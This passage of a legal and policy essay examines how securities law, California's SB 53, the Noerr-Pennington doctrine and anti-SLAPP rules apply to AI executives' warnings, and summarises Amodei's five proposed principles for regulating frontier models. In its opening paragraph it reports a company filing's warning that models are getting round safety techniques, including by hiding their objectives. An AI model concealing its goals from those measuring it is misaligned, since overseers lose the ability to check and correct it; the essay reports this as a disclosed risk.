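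Silence also carries legal risks. A company that sells shares must disclose serious risks in its registration statement, whether or not its executives discuss them in interviews. Nolan found an especially awkward example in Anthropic's statement, where the company warns that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because they have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn customers about a known danger.

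California has added duties specific to AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects some employees who report dangers. A year after the law passed, Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

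These duties still allow executives to stay silent about a lot. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under the main federal rule against securities fraud can't rely on a pure omission; they need a statement that the omission made misleading. So an executive who refuses to discuss catastrophe at a conference usually takes little legal risk, while one who says that everything is under control may take considerable risk. If lawyers did frighten executives into silence, the public would probably keep the formal disclosures but lose the plain words and the numbers. That would be a loss, because an interviewer can ask Amodei what he means by "really, really badly", while readers of a registration statement can't ask follow-up questions.

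It is also unclear how much a special rule would help. "Sorry Is Never Enough" (Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi, 2019) found that laws keeping doctors' apologies out of evidence did not generally reduce malpractice suits, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. A patient may learn from an apology that something went wrong, even if the patient's lawyer can't repeat it to a jury. A rule that kept Amodei's warnings out of court wouldn't stop plaintiffs from reading them and looking for better evidence.

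A warning quoted in a legislature should frighten executives less than one quoted in a lawsuit, because the speaker's company doesn't have to pay damages and any resulting law would also bind its competitors. An executive who wants such a law has a reason to speak more.

### Protection for people who ask for a law

American law protects lobbying even when the lobbyist has selfish reasons. In the 1950s a group of railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public and politicians against long-distance trucking, and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier truck loads. The firm made much of the campaign look like the work of independent citizens. The truckers sued under antitrust law and lost in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The Supreme Court ruled that asking the government for a law doesn't violate antitrust law, even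 if the purpose is to ruin a competitor. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court extended the protection to lobbying executive officials, and lawyers now call the rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

Sacks suspects Anthropic of exaggerating the risk of extinction to get a law that would hurt its competitors. Even if he is right, those competitors could almost never win a lawsuit over the lobbying. The main exception is sham lobbying, in which a company uses the petitioning process itself to harass a competitor and doesn't care about the result.

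A private agreement gets no such protection. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic pipe out of its model code. Many states routinely turned the code into law, but the Supreme Court held the vote wasn't petitioning because the association wasn't the government.

The subscribers suing four AI companies over the September slowdown object to what the companies allegedly agreed among themselves, not to their asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to the Associated Press. Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" is therefore legally safer than Altman's remark that the companies needn't wait for one. An exemption may take a long time, since Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which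 he would agree to one, Huamani reports.

Noerr-Pennington protects a company from liability for lobbying, but the Supreme Court noted in *Pennington* that a judge may still admit evidence of the lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of something else the company did. A plaintiff could quote Altman's Senate testimony to show what OpenAI knew, although nobody could sue him for giving it.

California's anti-SLAPP statute gives speakers another kind of protection. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit meant to punish someone for speaking up. Under section 425.16 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, a defendant can ask the judge early on to throw out a claim that arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has at least some merit. If the plaintiff can't, the case ends before the expensive stages and the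 plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees.

Anthropic would probably fail if it used this statute against the San Francisco plaintiffs, even though they quote its chief executive's speech. In *Park v. Board of Trustees of the California State University* (2017), Sungho Park, a professor, claimed that the university had denied him tenure because of his national origin. The university replied that his claim arose from protected comments made during the tenure process. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because Park was suing over the decision and the comments were only evidence of why the university had made it. The San Francisco plaintiffs are likewise suing over what the companies build and deploy. The statute also has an exception for some suits brought purely in the public interest, which may cover these plaintiffs, and another for enforcement actions by the attorney general, which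 covers Bonta.

The Constitution also limits what officials can do to a company that displeases them. Nolan reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the government violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, but a company deciding whether to criticise government policy on AI safety would surely follow the case.

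### Agreeing to a rule

Amodei's most recent requests to the government are more specific than his warnings. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law on the most advanced models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
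- Government agencies, or testers licensed by them, would test each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before developers could use a much stronger model to build the next one.
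- The government would moderate how fast the whole industry's models improve.

The government could also block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a defined procedure that guarded against arbitrary decisions. Developers would have to produce much of the safety evidence, but the government would apparently have to find an unacceptable risk before it could block a model. Advocates who want developers to prove safety first would get only part of what they want.

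In the essay, Amodei doesn't concede what the San Francisco plaintiffs say he concedes. He surely doesn't think AI is harmless, since he proposes blocking powers. But he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and thinks that developers and governments can make the risks very small by choosing well. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A plaintiff who quotes the essay to show that AI is uncontrollable would have to leave out most of its argument.

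People often agree to rules without admitting the facts that might justify them. For decades, companies that settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission have promised to obey an order without admitting or denying wrongdoing. A careful driver can support a lower speed limit on her own street because she fears how others might drive. Amodei's main reason for wanting a law is similar. He writes that even if most companies behave safely, a single company that doesn't could endanger the public.

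In the example of the $40 billion safety law, an executive's forecast gave a legislator evidence about the chance of disaster. If an executive agrees to a rule, that is evidence about its cost, because a company is unlikely to ask for a law that would destroy it. The evidence is better if the company already follows the rule. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

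Those steps don't show that Anthropic could easily live with everything Amodei proposes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the legal waiting period to last 60 to 90 days, several times what Anthropic has adopted. The gap may reflect the disadvantage of waiting while competitors don't. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei said the company's wait could lengthen. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. Requirements that Anthropic can bear might still ruin a start-up.

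Someone who agrees to one rule hasn't necessarily agreed to a stricter one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and now thinks 85 would have been fairer. He wants the car to stop. If it took six more generations of models to reach superintelligence, a 14-day wait for each would add only 12 weeks. Häggström can cite Amodei's fear as a reason to stop, but he can't claim that Amodei has agreed to that.

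Other people haven't consented at all. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so supporters would have to persuade many legislators who think Amodei is wrong about the danger or is asking for rules that suit him.
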